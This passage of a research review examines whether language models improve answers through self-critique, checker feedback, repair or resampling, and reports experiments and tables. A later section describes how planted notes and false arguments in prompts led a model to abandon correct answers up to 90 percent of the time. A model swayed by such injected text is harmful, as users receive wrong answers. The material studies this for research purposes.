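In translation, revising after a critique can give worse results than revising without one. Liu and colleagues found that quality rose by 0.39 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.70) when models produced a second version without a critique. When each model revised after evaluating its own translation, the average score fell from 83.46 to 81.40, and six of the seven models lost quality. The two results come from different sets of sentences and rely on an automatic quality measure. Still, a before-and-after study of self-critique alone would have missed the small benefit of a second pass.

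Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGEC*, found a similar loss in correcting Chinese grammar. Qwen3-8B corrected each sentence and then had one chance to revise its correction. Precision is the share of its edits that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary edits that it made. F0.5 combines the two, with more weight on precision.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
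| None (first correction only) | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Trained critic, verdict only | 20.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 |
| Trained critic, full critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.4 |

With the untrained critic, the model was in effect criticising itself, and both precision and recall fell. A verdict-only control replaced the trained critic's text with either "Incorrect; please try again" or "The answer is correct", so the text still indicated which corrections the critic had rejected. The model then fixed more errors but also made more bad edits. The verdict alone therefore can't explain the success of the full critique.

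The full critiques were often close to the answer. Chang and colleagues trained the critic on 253,223 examples, most of them written by a larger model that could see a reference correction. They kept only critiques that led Qwen3-8B to reproduce the reference exactly, and the sample critiques specify which words to replace and with what. The critic did not see references during the test, but it had learned a great deal about the task.

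After fine-tuning on grammar data, the reviser (Qwen3-8B) scored 52.5 without a critic, more than the untrained model scored with the full critique. Adding the critic raised the fine-tuned model's score by only 2 points. Most of the 27-point gain in the table therefore seems to come from grammatical knowledge that the untrained model lacked, and a smaller part from feedback on the particular attempt.

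### Restarting at the mistake or at a random step

A critique usually locates an error and explains it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the effect of giving only the location. They collected step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 and labelled the first mistake in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

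To correct a solution, they deleted everything from the mistake onwards and had PaLM 2 write a different step, then finish the solution from there. The prompt contained no comment on the error, so the length or tone of a critique could not influence the result. As a control, they restarted from a randomly chosen step. These are the repair and damage rates in percent:

| Task | Repair, at mistake | Repair, random step | Damage, at mistake | Damage, random step |
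|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Knowing the mistake's location raised the repair rate on every task. But the random restart is a weaker treatment than a fresh attempt, because a restart after the mistake keeps the mistake, and the random choice could also be "no mistake", which left the solution unchanged. Starting over from the first step might have repaired more. The labels also lowered the damage rates, because a solution labelled as free of mistakes was never retried. The break-even requirement still applies. Tyen and colleagues calculate that restarting at the mistake in the object-tracking task would raise accuracy to 68.6 percent if it started at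 50 percent, but lower it to 92.8 percent if it started at 99 percent.

The models of 2023 were poor at locating mistakes themselves. GPT-4, the best of five tested, identified the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) in 52.9 percent of solutions, and PaLM 2 did so in at most 24.7 percent. When Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying accuracy, repair rates on most tasks exceeded damage rates only once accuracy reached about 60 to 70 percent.

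### Revising towards a stated goal

Sometimes the request to revise already contains most of the guidance needed to improve an answer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model answer provocative prompts, criticise its answers according to written principles, and rewrite them to be less harmful. The researchers also tried asking for the rewrite directly, without a critique. Critiques clearly helped small models, but made only a slight difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers.

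A large model told to remove harmful content may not need a separate list of faults. The researchers kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent, even if they don't improve its revisions.

Feedback can help even when it is wrong. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that revise their own prompts instead of their answers. The model attempts some training questions, writes feedback on the results and uses it to rewrite the prompt for future questions. Some researchers call this feedback a "textual gradient", after the calculation used to adjust a neural network's parameters during training. If the analogy held, training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse.

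Melcer and colleagues put false answers into the training material for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of three test sets. Leaving the answers out significantly reduced accuracy on only one set, a logic puzzle about liars. However, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. With 30 runs per condition, it had a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect. The variant that tested each new prompt before adopting it used five runs and had only a 12 percent chance of detecting an effect that size.

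One successful prompt shows how false feedback can help. In the liar puzzle, the model often answered "unknown" when a definite answer existed. A critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a complete solution, and the resulting prompt stated that these puzzles always have definite answers. This false statement improved accuracy because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer. The false labels made the verdict untrue but still showed the model's real behaviour, so this control tests whether feedback has to be correct, not whether it has to be about the task.

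Mismatched feedback did seem to lead to worse results in *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Agents that repeatedly modified their own software could read records of earlier changes that had failed. They solved 45 percent of 225 coding tasks with the true records and 38 percent with shuffled records of the same length. But the agents could also switch to a different underlying model, and the full system solved only 34 percent without that option. Some of the 7-point difference may therefore come from which model the agents chose and when.

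### How much the second pass contributes

Where a critique helped, another pass without it usually produced a substantial part of the gain. It produced 25 percent of the gain on Self-Refine's code task. On WritingBench, it produced 35 percent of the gain with the trained critic and 65 percent of the gain with the untrained one. Restarting at a random step produced about half as many repairs as restarting at the mistake, averaged over the five tasks. These shares don't carry over directly to other tasks, but they are too large to ignore when estimating what critiques contribute.

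The content of a critique matters most when it gives the reviser usable information it lacks, such as the location of an error or a grammatical rule. Training can give a critic that knowledge. A model that criticises itself without such training has no such advantage, and its critiques lowered quality in both the translation and grammar experiments. Self-Refine is the main exception, where feedback beat no feedback by 2.7 points on code and by much more on sentiment reversal. Repeating that test with current models would also require shuffled critiques, to show how much of the lead depends on what the model identified in its own answer.

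## Repair with tests or an external checker

Models often miss errors when reviewing their own answers, but for some tasks an outside checker can find them. For example, a test suite can run a model's program, or a short script can verify the solution to a puzzle. Repair loops that use a checker often show large gains, though the checker affects the result in three ways at once.

A test or external checker selects answers, because the loop keeps whatever passes, as with oracle stopping. A rejection prompts the model to try again and rules out the answer it has just given. The checker may also supply information about the error. If it rejects 15 km/h in the cyclist example, its message might be only "wrong", or it might add that 40 km at 15 km/h takes 2 hours 40 minutes, while the cyclist rode for 3 hours.

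An experimenter can measure the effect of selection alone by combining the same checker with blind resampling, in which the model keeps answering the original question until an answer passes or the attempts run out. In further conditions, the experimenter can tell the model only that its answer was wrong, or give it a detailed message.

### GPT-4 with a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, examined the parts of such a loop. They gave GPT-4 100 puzzles of each of four kinds, all of which a program can check without error. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld requires planning the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with disguised names, and the Game of 24 is the arithmetic puzzle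 described earlier. The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds, with all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Procedure | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique, no checker | 2 | 3 | 55 | 0 |
| Vote among 15 answers, no checker | 14 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
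| Checker, "wrong" only | 38 | 36 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker, first error named | 37 | 38 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, all errors named | 34 | not run | 83 | 6 |
| Checker, 15 blind samples | 40 | 28 | 68 | 9 |
| Checker, 25 blind samples | 44 | 42 | 72 | 14 |

On graph colouring, selecting among repeated attempts can account for the whole gain. GPT-4 solved 34 to 38 percent of the puzzles with feedback and 40 percent when it was given the original question up to 15 times. With 100 graphs, differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that naming the badly coloured connections helped. Repeating the original question also used fewer tokens, because the feedback prompts grew longer with every failed attempt.

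Self-critique did very badly here because GPT-4 judged colourings poorly. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so it rarely kept a correct first answer. The loop kept revising until it ran out of rounds, often ending with a worse answer. GPT-4's critiques also cited connections that were not in the graph.

Blocksworld is the exception. When the checker named the first error, GPT-4 solved 87 percent of the puzzles, compared with 68 percent for the same number of blind samples. That gap is too large to be chance. GPT-4 solved only 60 percent when told just that its answer was wrong, so the details of the error mattered. Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the level of feedback made very little difference therefore holds only for the other three puzzles. Detailed feedback may have helped more in Blocksworld because planning errors are easier to act on. The checker names an impossible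 move and the condition it fails to meet, whereas recolouring one point of a graph can create a new conflict elsewhere.

Self-critique also helped on Blocksworld, raising the score from 40 to 55 percent, while a vote among 15 answers reached 42 percent. GPT-4 rejected only about 15 percent of correct plans, so its verdicts did much less harm than on graph colouring. With detailed feedback from a sound checker, it still solved about 30 more puzzles per hundred than with self-critique.

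### Repairing programs

For programs, the usual checker is a set of tests. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with blind resampling, with the same number of programs allowed for each. In the repair condition, the model read the error message, explained the fault and wrote a new version. A problem counted as solved if any program passed the tests.

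Whether repair beat resampling depended on the split between first attempts and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many programs and repaired each one once. Ten first attempts with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 programs written from scratch. Two first attempts with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of 22 programs written from scratch. The best split gained 8 percent over resampling. GPT-3.5 gained very little on the same problems, and only when it began with many programs.

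Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were limiting repair. They took 40 of GPT-4's failed programs and collected two human explanations of the faults in each, drawing on 16 people in total. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3 percent with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6 percent with the human ones. On the hardest problems, it rose from 3.7 to 14.7 percent. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

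Both conditions started from the same failed programs, so the difference must come from the explanations. This is good evidence of a content effect, although a programmer's explanation contains far more than a test result. Explanations from a stronger model also helped weaker models do better than they did by resampling. However, the comparison leaves out the option of having the stronger model write the programs itself, which a user with access to it could do.

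Newer models seem to do better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025. All of them improved when they could repair failed programs up to four times. For four models, Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh samples on the 164 problems of HumanEval.

| Model | Solved with repair (%) | Solved with fresh samples (%) | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh samples |
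|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Repair solved more problems than resampling with two models, tied with one and solved fewer with the smallest, while using 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens. The differences were small, at four to six problems out of 164. Arimbur points out that repair ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely next token, while resampling ran at 0.8. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of error messages from the effect of randomness, which would require a repair condition that also runs at 0.8.

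Repair probably used fewer tokens because it stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling appears to have drawn five programs for every problem, including those already solved. The number of problems solved in each round implies that Qwen3 32B made about 225 calls with repair, at roughly 450 tokens each. Resampling made 820 calls, five for each of the 164 problems, at about 270 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and needed about 225 calls, it would have used around 60,000 tokens, well below the 102,000 for repair. The same estimate favours resampling for the other three models. The results still suggest that repair is competitive for capable models.

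*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues found that repeated repair can do worse than repeated sampling in competitive programming, because the main difficulty is understanding the problem. A model that has misunderstood a problem may need a new approach more than a correction to the old one.

### Separating the failed program from the facts about it

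A repair prompt usually contains the failed program, test results and a request to try again. In the experiment described earlier, İşcan tested these parts separately on 290 cases that small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) had already failed eight times. The models wrote four new Python programs per case in each condition. A case counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible tests and other tests that never appeared in any prompt.

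| Added to the task description | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| Facts from running the failed program | 15 |
| The failed program and generic filler | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The facts were up to six visible tests that the program had failed, each with its input and required output. The filler used the same layout and number of bullet points but contained only general statements about requirements.

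Showing a model its failed program worked much worse than blind resampling. The model solved 25 cases only with blind resampling and 7 only when shown the program. Adding the facts made up the loss, with 21 cases solved only with the facts and 3 only without them. Adding filler instead helped much less. The model solved 22 cases only with the facts and 7 only with filler, so the gain did not come merely from a longer prompt.

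But prompting with the failed program and its facts did no better than blind resampling. Each solved 26 cases, and only 6 of those were the same. Two separate runs of blind resampling would also solve partly different cases when successes are this rare, so the small overlap doesn't show that repair can solve cases that resampling can't. Prompting with the facts but not the failed program solved 15 cases, compared with 26 for blind resampling, although that gap could be chance. İşcan's interpretation is that the facts undo the harm done by including the failed program in the prompt, and the numbers fit this.

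The prompts with a failed program also included an instruction saying that the attempt had failed and that the model should write a different solution. İşcan tested that instruction without the failed program in a sixth condition, and the models solved 23 cases, about as many as with blind resampling, so the instruction was not the main cause of the harm. The failed program seems the likely cause, but it also made the prompt about three times as long. No condition added unrelated code of the same length, so the extra length could also be responsible.

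The benefit of facts over filler is less certain than the main result suggests. In a separate sample of 60 cases, facts did better in one case and filler in three, too few to be conclusive. İşcan also noticed that repair had seemed especially effective when the failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, solving 10 more of 109 such cases than blind resampling. In a new run on 69 such cases, the lead over resampling fell to 6, and the lead over filler was only 1. Regression to the mean would produce this shrinkage, because İşcan had chosen the subgroup for its large difference.

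In Verma's experiment with small code models, failed programs likewise did harm, but the feedback's content had no significant benefit. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved 6 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks when they saw their failed program with placebo feedback than when they started afresh. Real test feedback improved on the placebo by 0 and 2.6 points, neither significant. With 7 billion parameters, no condition was significantly better than blind resampling. When the model reflected on the failure, it solved 0.8 points more tasks, which was also not significant, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

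### Why a failed attempt invites repetition

Small models may do worse after seeing a failed attempt because they copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked on office tasks by calling software tools, for example to create a calendar event. Gumaan took a correct call, introduced a mistake such as a missing argument, and calculated how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after seeing it fail.

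After the failure appeared in the prompt, the faulty call's average probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. The correct call also became more likely, since it shared most of its text with the faulty one, but its probability rose less.

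Gumaan tested whether the models had misunderstood the error message by replacing it with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83 percent of it to the text of the call. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference. A harness (the software that runs the agent) can therefore keep the diagnosis and leave out the text of the call, which the model tends to copy.

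Simply deleting the failed attempt, however, made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as with the standard prompt in this experiment, because the agents used no randomness and the same prompt always produced the same call. Deleting the attempt did not change task success. Blind resampling needs some randomness to be a useful alternative to repair. Gumaan also mainly measured how often models repeated mistakes written by the experimenter, which may differ from the mistakes models make themselves.

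### Scrambled feedback for models that write tests

A checker can also give feedback to a model that writes tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two Qwen models write tests meant to expose faulty solutions to programming problems. The feedback after each round identified the known faulty programs that each test had caught. They scored the final tests by the share of other faulty programs they caught.

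The placebo feedback matched the real feedback in layout, amount of history and numbers of faults caught, but scrambled which test had caught which program. On 114 problems, real feedback lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 6.1 points compared with independent resampling, and the placebo lowered it by 6.2. For Qwen3.5-9B, real feedback raised the score by 2.7 points and the placebo raised it by 3.2. Both models did about as well with scrambled details as with correct ones. Without the placebo, we might have concluded that the details harmed one model and helped the other.

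A second set of 138 problems left more room for a small content effect. Real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9) and by 0.3 for Qwen3.5 (−1.4 to 2.0). Both results were inconclusive under the rule that Liang and colleagues had set before generating the tests. The advantage of real feedback for Qwen2.5 disappeared when they compared equal numbers of usable tests. The placebo still showed how many faults the model had caught, so the comparison measures only the value of knowing which test caught which fault. General information about progress might still have helped.

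Liang and colleagues also show that an unreliable checker can make a method look better than it is. A common shortcut is to run a new test input through one accepted program and treat the output as correct. But if the input breaks the rules of the problem, another program that gives a different output isn't necessarily faulty. With this shortcut, mechanically altering the model's tests seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. When other accepted programs checked the same tests, the gain fell to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. With the same number of candidate tests, asking the model for new ones did 6 to 19 points better than altering the old ones.

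A program's test suite can be too lenient in a similar way. In İşcan's experiment, blind resampling produced a program that passed the visible tests in 42 cases, but only 26 of these also had one that passed the hidden tests. When the prompt included the failed program and facts about it, 35 cases had a program that passed the visible tests, and 26 of these also had one that passed the hidden tests. Arimbur used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so some programs counted as repaired may pass those tests without being correct in general.

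### When repair should beat another attempt

Across the studies, blind resampling with a checker can produce much of the gain that a repair loop shows over a single attempt, and a failed program in the prompt can handicap a small model. The results differ on whether informative feedback makes repair better than resampling. Repair with such feedback beat resampling for GPT-4 on Blocksworld and, by a small margin, on APPS, and perhaps for two of Arimbur's larger models, but not for the small models of İşcan and Verma.

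After a failure, repair is better than resampling if the model is more likely to fix the old answer than to produce a correct one from scratch. Olausson and colleagues found that these two probabilities tend to rise together, since problems that are easy to repair are often easy to solve from scratch. A stronger model might still gain more from repair because it may copy less from the failed attempt. In SmolLM2, the only model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, larger models were less likely to repeat the failed call, and the harm in Verma's experiment was no longer significant at 7 billion parameters. Repair might also help a stronger model more because its remaining errors are often on questions it would rarely get right by resampling, so specific information is more useful.

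Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. GPT-3.5's advantage over resampling reached 34 percent on the hardest APPS problems, but feedback did not help GPT-4 on hard graphs. The model also has to be able to use the feedback to improve its answer, and this ability varies widely.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct feedback on short texts. The texts had to have an exact number of words, contain certain words in certain places, or meet several rules about their sentences. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 percent, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4 percent.

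Model size only roughly predicted success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8 percent of cases and Qwen3 32B in 56.0 percent. On the word-count task, Llama also beat three other models by 42 to 77 points when both models revised the same drafts, so better first drafts don't explain its success. Across the three tasks, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. For word-count runs that had begun to repeat drafts, Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation and kept only the task, the current draft and its feedback. Two models then produced new drafts far more often, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

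The main comparison has no resampling condition, so it doesn't show how often a fresh draft would have succeeded. It does show that the best current models can act on exact feedback almost perfectly in these tasks, so it is risky to apply İşcan's and Verma's results to those models. The placebo tests of checker feedback described here used models of at most 9 billion parameters. The closest evidence for a larger model comes from Stechly and colleagues, who compared telling GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong with giving it detailed errors.

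## Prompt wording and unreadable answers

Before concluding that a critique improved an answer, an experimenter has to rule out two simpler explanations. The second prompt may have described the task better than the first, or the grader may have been unable to read the first answer. A prompt's wording can also affect whether the grader can read an answer, because it influences whether the model finishes the answer and puts it where the grader looks.

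### Moving the instruction into the first prompt

Huang and colleagues examined the first prompt in one of the tasks from Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine, in which a model writes a text using 20 to 30 given concepts and is scored on the share that appear. The prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to include every concept and ran GPT-3.5 with both versions of the prompt.

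| First prompt | First answer (1 call) | After revision (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the instruction to use all concepts | 81.8 | 75.1 |

In the rerun, revision added 8 points with seven calls, while the extra instruction added 29 points with one. When the first prompt already contained the instruction, revision lowered the score by 7 points. The feedback could still have been useful with the original prompt, since it listed concepts missing from the draft, but the model mostly needed a clear statement of the task. The score doesn't measure style, so a revision that dropped a few concepts to make the text read better would score lower.

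A better first prompt can match revision on arithmetic too. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, introduced CorrectBench, which compares self-correction methods on seven test sets. Averaged over nine models, a plain prompt scored 86.5 percent on GSM8K, Self-Refine scored 91.7, and a single call with an instruction to think step by step scored 92.0. On MATH's competition problems, however, that instruction lowered the score from 75.1 to 72.6 percent, while Self-Refine raised it to 81.8, so this change of wording can't account for every gain.

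### Leading and neutral review prompts

The second prompt can also make a model change its answer. Asking GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer roughly halved its score on CommonSenseQA, and Llama3-8B abandoned many more right answers when asked "Are you sure?" than when asked the same question again.

Huang and colleagues suggest that with a well-designed first prompt, the model's first answer should already be its best. A review request adds text to the prompt, and the model then produces an answer that suits the question and the request together. If the request implies that something is wrong, a changed answer suits the combined prompt better.

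In 2024, Dancheng Liu and colleagues replied that models can correct themselves under fairer conditions. PromptLayer, a software company, summarizes their paper in *Can LLMs Really Fix Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and lists two conditions, a review prompt that doesn't hint at an error and a temperature of zero. Neutral wording should reduce the damage rate. It is less clear why zero temperature would help. Purely random changes cancel out on average, so removing them should make the results steadier without turning an average loss into a gain.

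Huang and colleagues had already tried more neutral prompts at zero temperature with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, on 200 questions from each test set. These are the accuracies after one round of review:

| Review prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Assume the answer could be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 88.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
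| Decide whether it is right, and if not, find the problems | 90.0 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 26.0 |
| Verify whether it is right, and explain | 91.0 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 24.0 |

Accuracy fell in all twelve cases, and a second round left every score below its starting point. The size of the fall depended heavily on the wording. With the "verify" prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got only one fewer GSM8K question right. The same prompt was the best of the three for Llama 2 on GSM8K and the worst on CommonSenseQA, so a wording that works well on one test may not on another. Llama 2's lowest score, 24 percent, is close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Huang and colleagues did not count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, so formatting problems could explain part of that fall.

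Newer models mostly keep their answers when the prompt is neutral. Chen and colleagues used the prompt "Review your reasoning above; fix errors if needed, else keep the answer" at zero temperature. On arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 changed at most about 3 percent of their readable answers. The neutral prompt thus avoided the large losses of 2023, but with so few changes, it could produce only small gains.

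*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) mainly studies how advice can lead a model to abandon a right answer, but its control conditions also measure the effect of a neutral request. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 multiple-choice questions on which it had been inconsistent, each with the options in three different orders. It then received its own reasoning and answer, with a request to keep or change the answer. It changed 2.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 8.5 percent of its wrong ones.

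In another control, Ni ran the original prompt again at zero temperature without showing the model its first answer. Of the right answers, 5.2 percent became wrong, and 21.4 percent of the wrong ones became right, so the rerun corrected more answers than asking the model to reconsider did. Answers can change between runs even at zero temperature because computation on graphics chips is not exactly reproducible, and a tiny numerical difference can change the result on borderline questions.

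Both rates after the neutral request are about 40 percent of the corresponding rates in the rerun. Uniform anchoring, in which the model keeps its first answer more often whether it was right or wrong, would produce this pattern. There were probably few wrong first answers, so the comparison is rough and could have missed a modest ability to detect errors.

### Extra text without a critique

In Ni's main experiments, the prompt contained a note recommending a wrong option. Without a note, the model's error rate on 300 of the questions was 0.9 percent. A hesitant note from "another participant", placed after the options, raised the rate to 6.6 percent. A confident note from the "session organiser" in the same place raised it to 49.9 percent. Adding a false argument and moving the note before the question raised it to 90.0 percent.

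The note's position in the prompt had opposite effects on short notes and arguments. Averaged over several versions of the note, a bare recommendation led to an error rate of 21.7 percent when placed after the options and 10.9 percent when placed in the system message, the part of the prompt that precedes the user's text. With the false argument attached, the note led to an error rate of 67.2 percent when placed just before the question and 40.4 percent when placed after the options. A real critique and a placebo therefore need the same position, stated source and tone of confidence.

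Ni also varied whether the model could see its first answer. On questions the model had answered inconsistently, a note naming a wrong option without explanation led it to abandon 27.6 percent of its right answers when it could not see its earlier work and 1.9 percent when it could. The model kept its right answers about as often when the same work was labelled as another participant's. But seeing the earlier work also made the model less likely to correct its wrong answers. After a note that named the right option without explanation, it corrected 80.2 percent of them when it could not see the earlier work and only 23.3 percent when it could. When the note also explained why the option was right, the model corrected 71.4 percent even with the earlier work in view. Explaining the right answer can therefore lead to many more corrections than just naming it, although these explanations came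 from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Text without useful information also made a difference. When Ni attached everyday sentences about fog, tomatoes and soup to the bare wrong note, errors fell by 4 to 7 points at every position. In another condition, Ni replaced the model's earlier answer with filler such as "I should go through this step by step." On the inconsistent questions, Ni detected no effect of the filler on how the model responded to advice, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out an effect of several points. On the 300 reliable questions, errors after a false argument were 3.9 points higher with the filler than without it (95 percent interval 1.3 to 6.7). Ni concludes that the filler is "not shown to be inert".

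The filler may not be the only cause of the 3.9 points, because the filler condition also ended with a request to keep or change the answer, which the comparison condition lacked. All these results come from one model and one source of questions. Still, experimenters can't assume that either kind of empty text has no effect on answers, and shifts of 4 to 7 points are larger than several of the content effects in earlier sections. Experimenters who use a placebo critique should therefore also run a second pass with nothing in the critique's place.

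The wording of added text may matter more than its length. Irrelevant code made no difference in Gu and colleagues' experiments, but the single word "Wait" greatly reduced the blind spots measured in *Self-Correction Bench*. "Wait" contains no critique, but it is closer to a leading prompt than to filler because it suggests that a correction may follow. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, repeating the question alone raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K.

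### Splitting a gain into content and format

A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as after a marker or inside a box. To measure format repair, Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = content + recovery − loss

Among questions where both answers are readable, the content part is the number that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. Recovery counts questions where the first answer was unreadable and the second was right. Loss counts questions where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable. Each part is expressed as a share of all questions. The split is exact because the grader counts every unreadable answer as wrong.

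For example, the rise from 60 to 68 right answers in the earlier example, with 12 repairs and 4 damaged answers, could have come about like this:

| First answer | Second answer | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | 83 | 3 | 2 | +1 (content) |
| Unreadable | Readable | 12 | 9 | 0 | +9 (recovery) |
| Readable | Unreadable | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 (loss) |
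| Unreadable | Unreadable | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 12 | 4 | +8 |

Only 1 of the 8 points comes from the model changing one readable answer to another. The apparent repair rate is 30 percent, but among questions where both answers were readable, the model repaired 3 of 25 wrong answers, or 12 percent.

Chen and colleagues applied the split to 29 combinations of model and task. The models were four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 12B. The tasks included mathematics, programming, multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and ARC, and short factual questions such as those in TriviaQA. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

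| Model and test set | Total change | Content | Recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | 0.7 |

The largest gains came almost entirely from recovery. In the 12 combinations where at least 5 percent of first answers were unreadable, the format effect (recovery minus loss) was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. Gemma changed no readable answers on any of its three test sets. TriviaQA was an exception, with a small gain in content for both Qwen models tested on it.

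Qwen3.5-2B's score on MMLU rose by 8 points because format repair more than offset the net harm from its changes to readable answers. The content effect was negative in five of the six combinations with the two smallest models, which changed far more readable answers than the larger ones did. Chen and colleagues caution that the four Qwen models compared are too few to establish a general rule about size.

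The format of the answer can also interfere with a published method. Chen and colleagues reran a protocol called IoE, whose prompt tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise update it. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 improved from 74.9 to 77.1 percent with this prompt. In the rerun on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B went from 81.8 to 81.5 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B fell from 89.5 to 85.5. A further prompt to choose between conflicting answers brought the 9B model back to 88.2. The protocol marks the final answer with pairs of hash signs, which Qwen models also use for headings, and this disrupted automatic grading. Among readable answers, the final content effect was zero for the 4B model and a gain of half a point for the 9B model. The original result may still hold for GPT-3.5, but nobody can check it on that version because OpenAI has retired it.

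### The same models with different prompts

Chen and colleagues found the format problem when they examined their early runs. Their prompts had shown a placeholder where the answer should go, and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. The review prompt also encouraged models to write a full new solution, and they often reached the token limit before stating an answer. Chen and colleagues then replaced the placeholder with worked examples, asked for shorter revisions and raised the token limits.

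Switching from the old prompt to the new one turned an apparent loss from self-correction into a gain in three of the eight combinations of model and task tested, and a gain into a loss in one. The format column below shows recovery minus loss.

| Model and test set | Old total | Old content | Old format | New total | New content | New format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
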